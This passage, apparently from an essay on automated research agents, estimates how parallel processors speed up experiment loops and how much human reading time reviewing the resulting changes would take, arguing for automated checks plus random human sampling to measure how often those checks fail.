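Processors are easier to add than people. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight processors gave about eight times the throughput of one, because the agents don't wait for each other. The gain is smaller when experiments are short. In AutoScientists, four processors were only 2.2 times as fast as one, because the agents' reasoning took about as long as the five-minute runs.

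With an eightfold speedup, the 400-run plan with faulty code would finish in about four hours and adopt about 15 changes. Over a full day, it would adopt about 90, and a person who spent ten minutes reading each one would need 15 hours. If the model and the rewriting agent first removed most of the faulty ones, reading the rest would still take nearly eight hours.

Checks on a busy loop should therefore be judged by how many errors they catch per hour of a person's attention. Automated checks should come first, even when a person would do them better. People can then focus on what those checks don't cover, such as whether the metric still fits the question and whether the explanation follows from the experiments. They should also read a random sample of the changes that passed, to find out how often the automated checks fail. The sample can't be too small, because finding no faults in ten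 changes only rules out a fault rate above about 26%. Finding none in thirty would rule out a rate above about 10%, but reading that many would take five hours.
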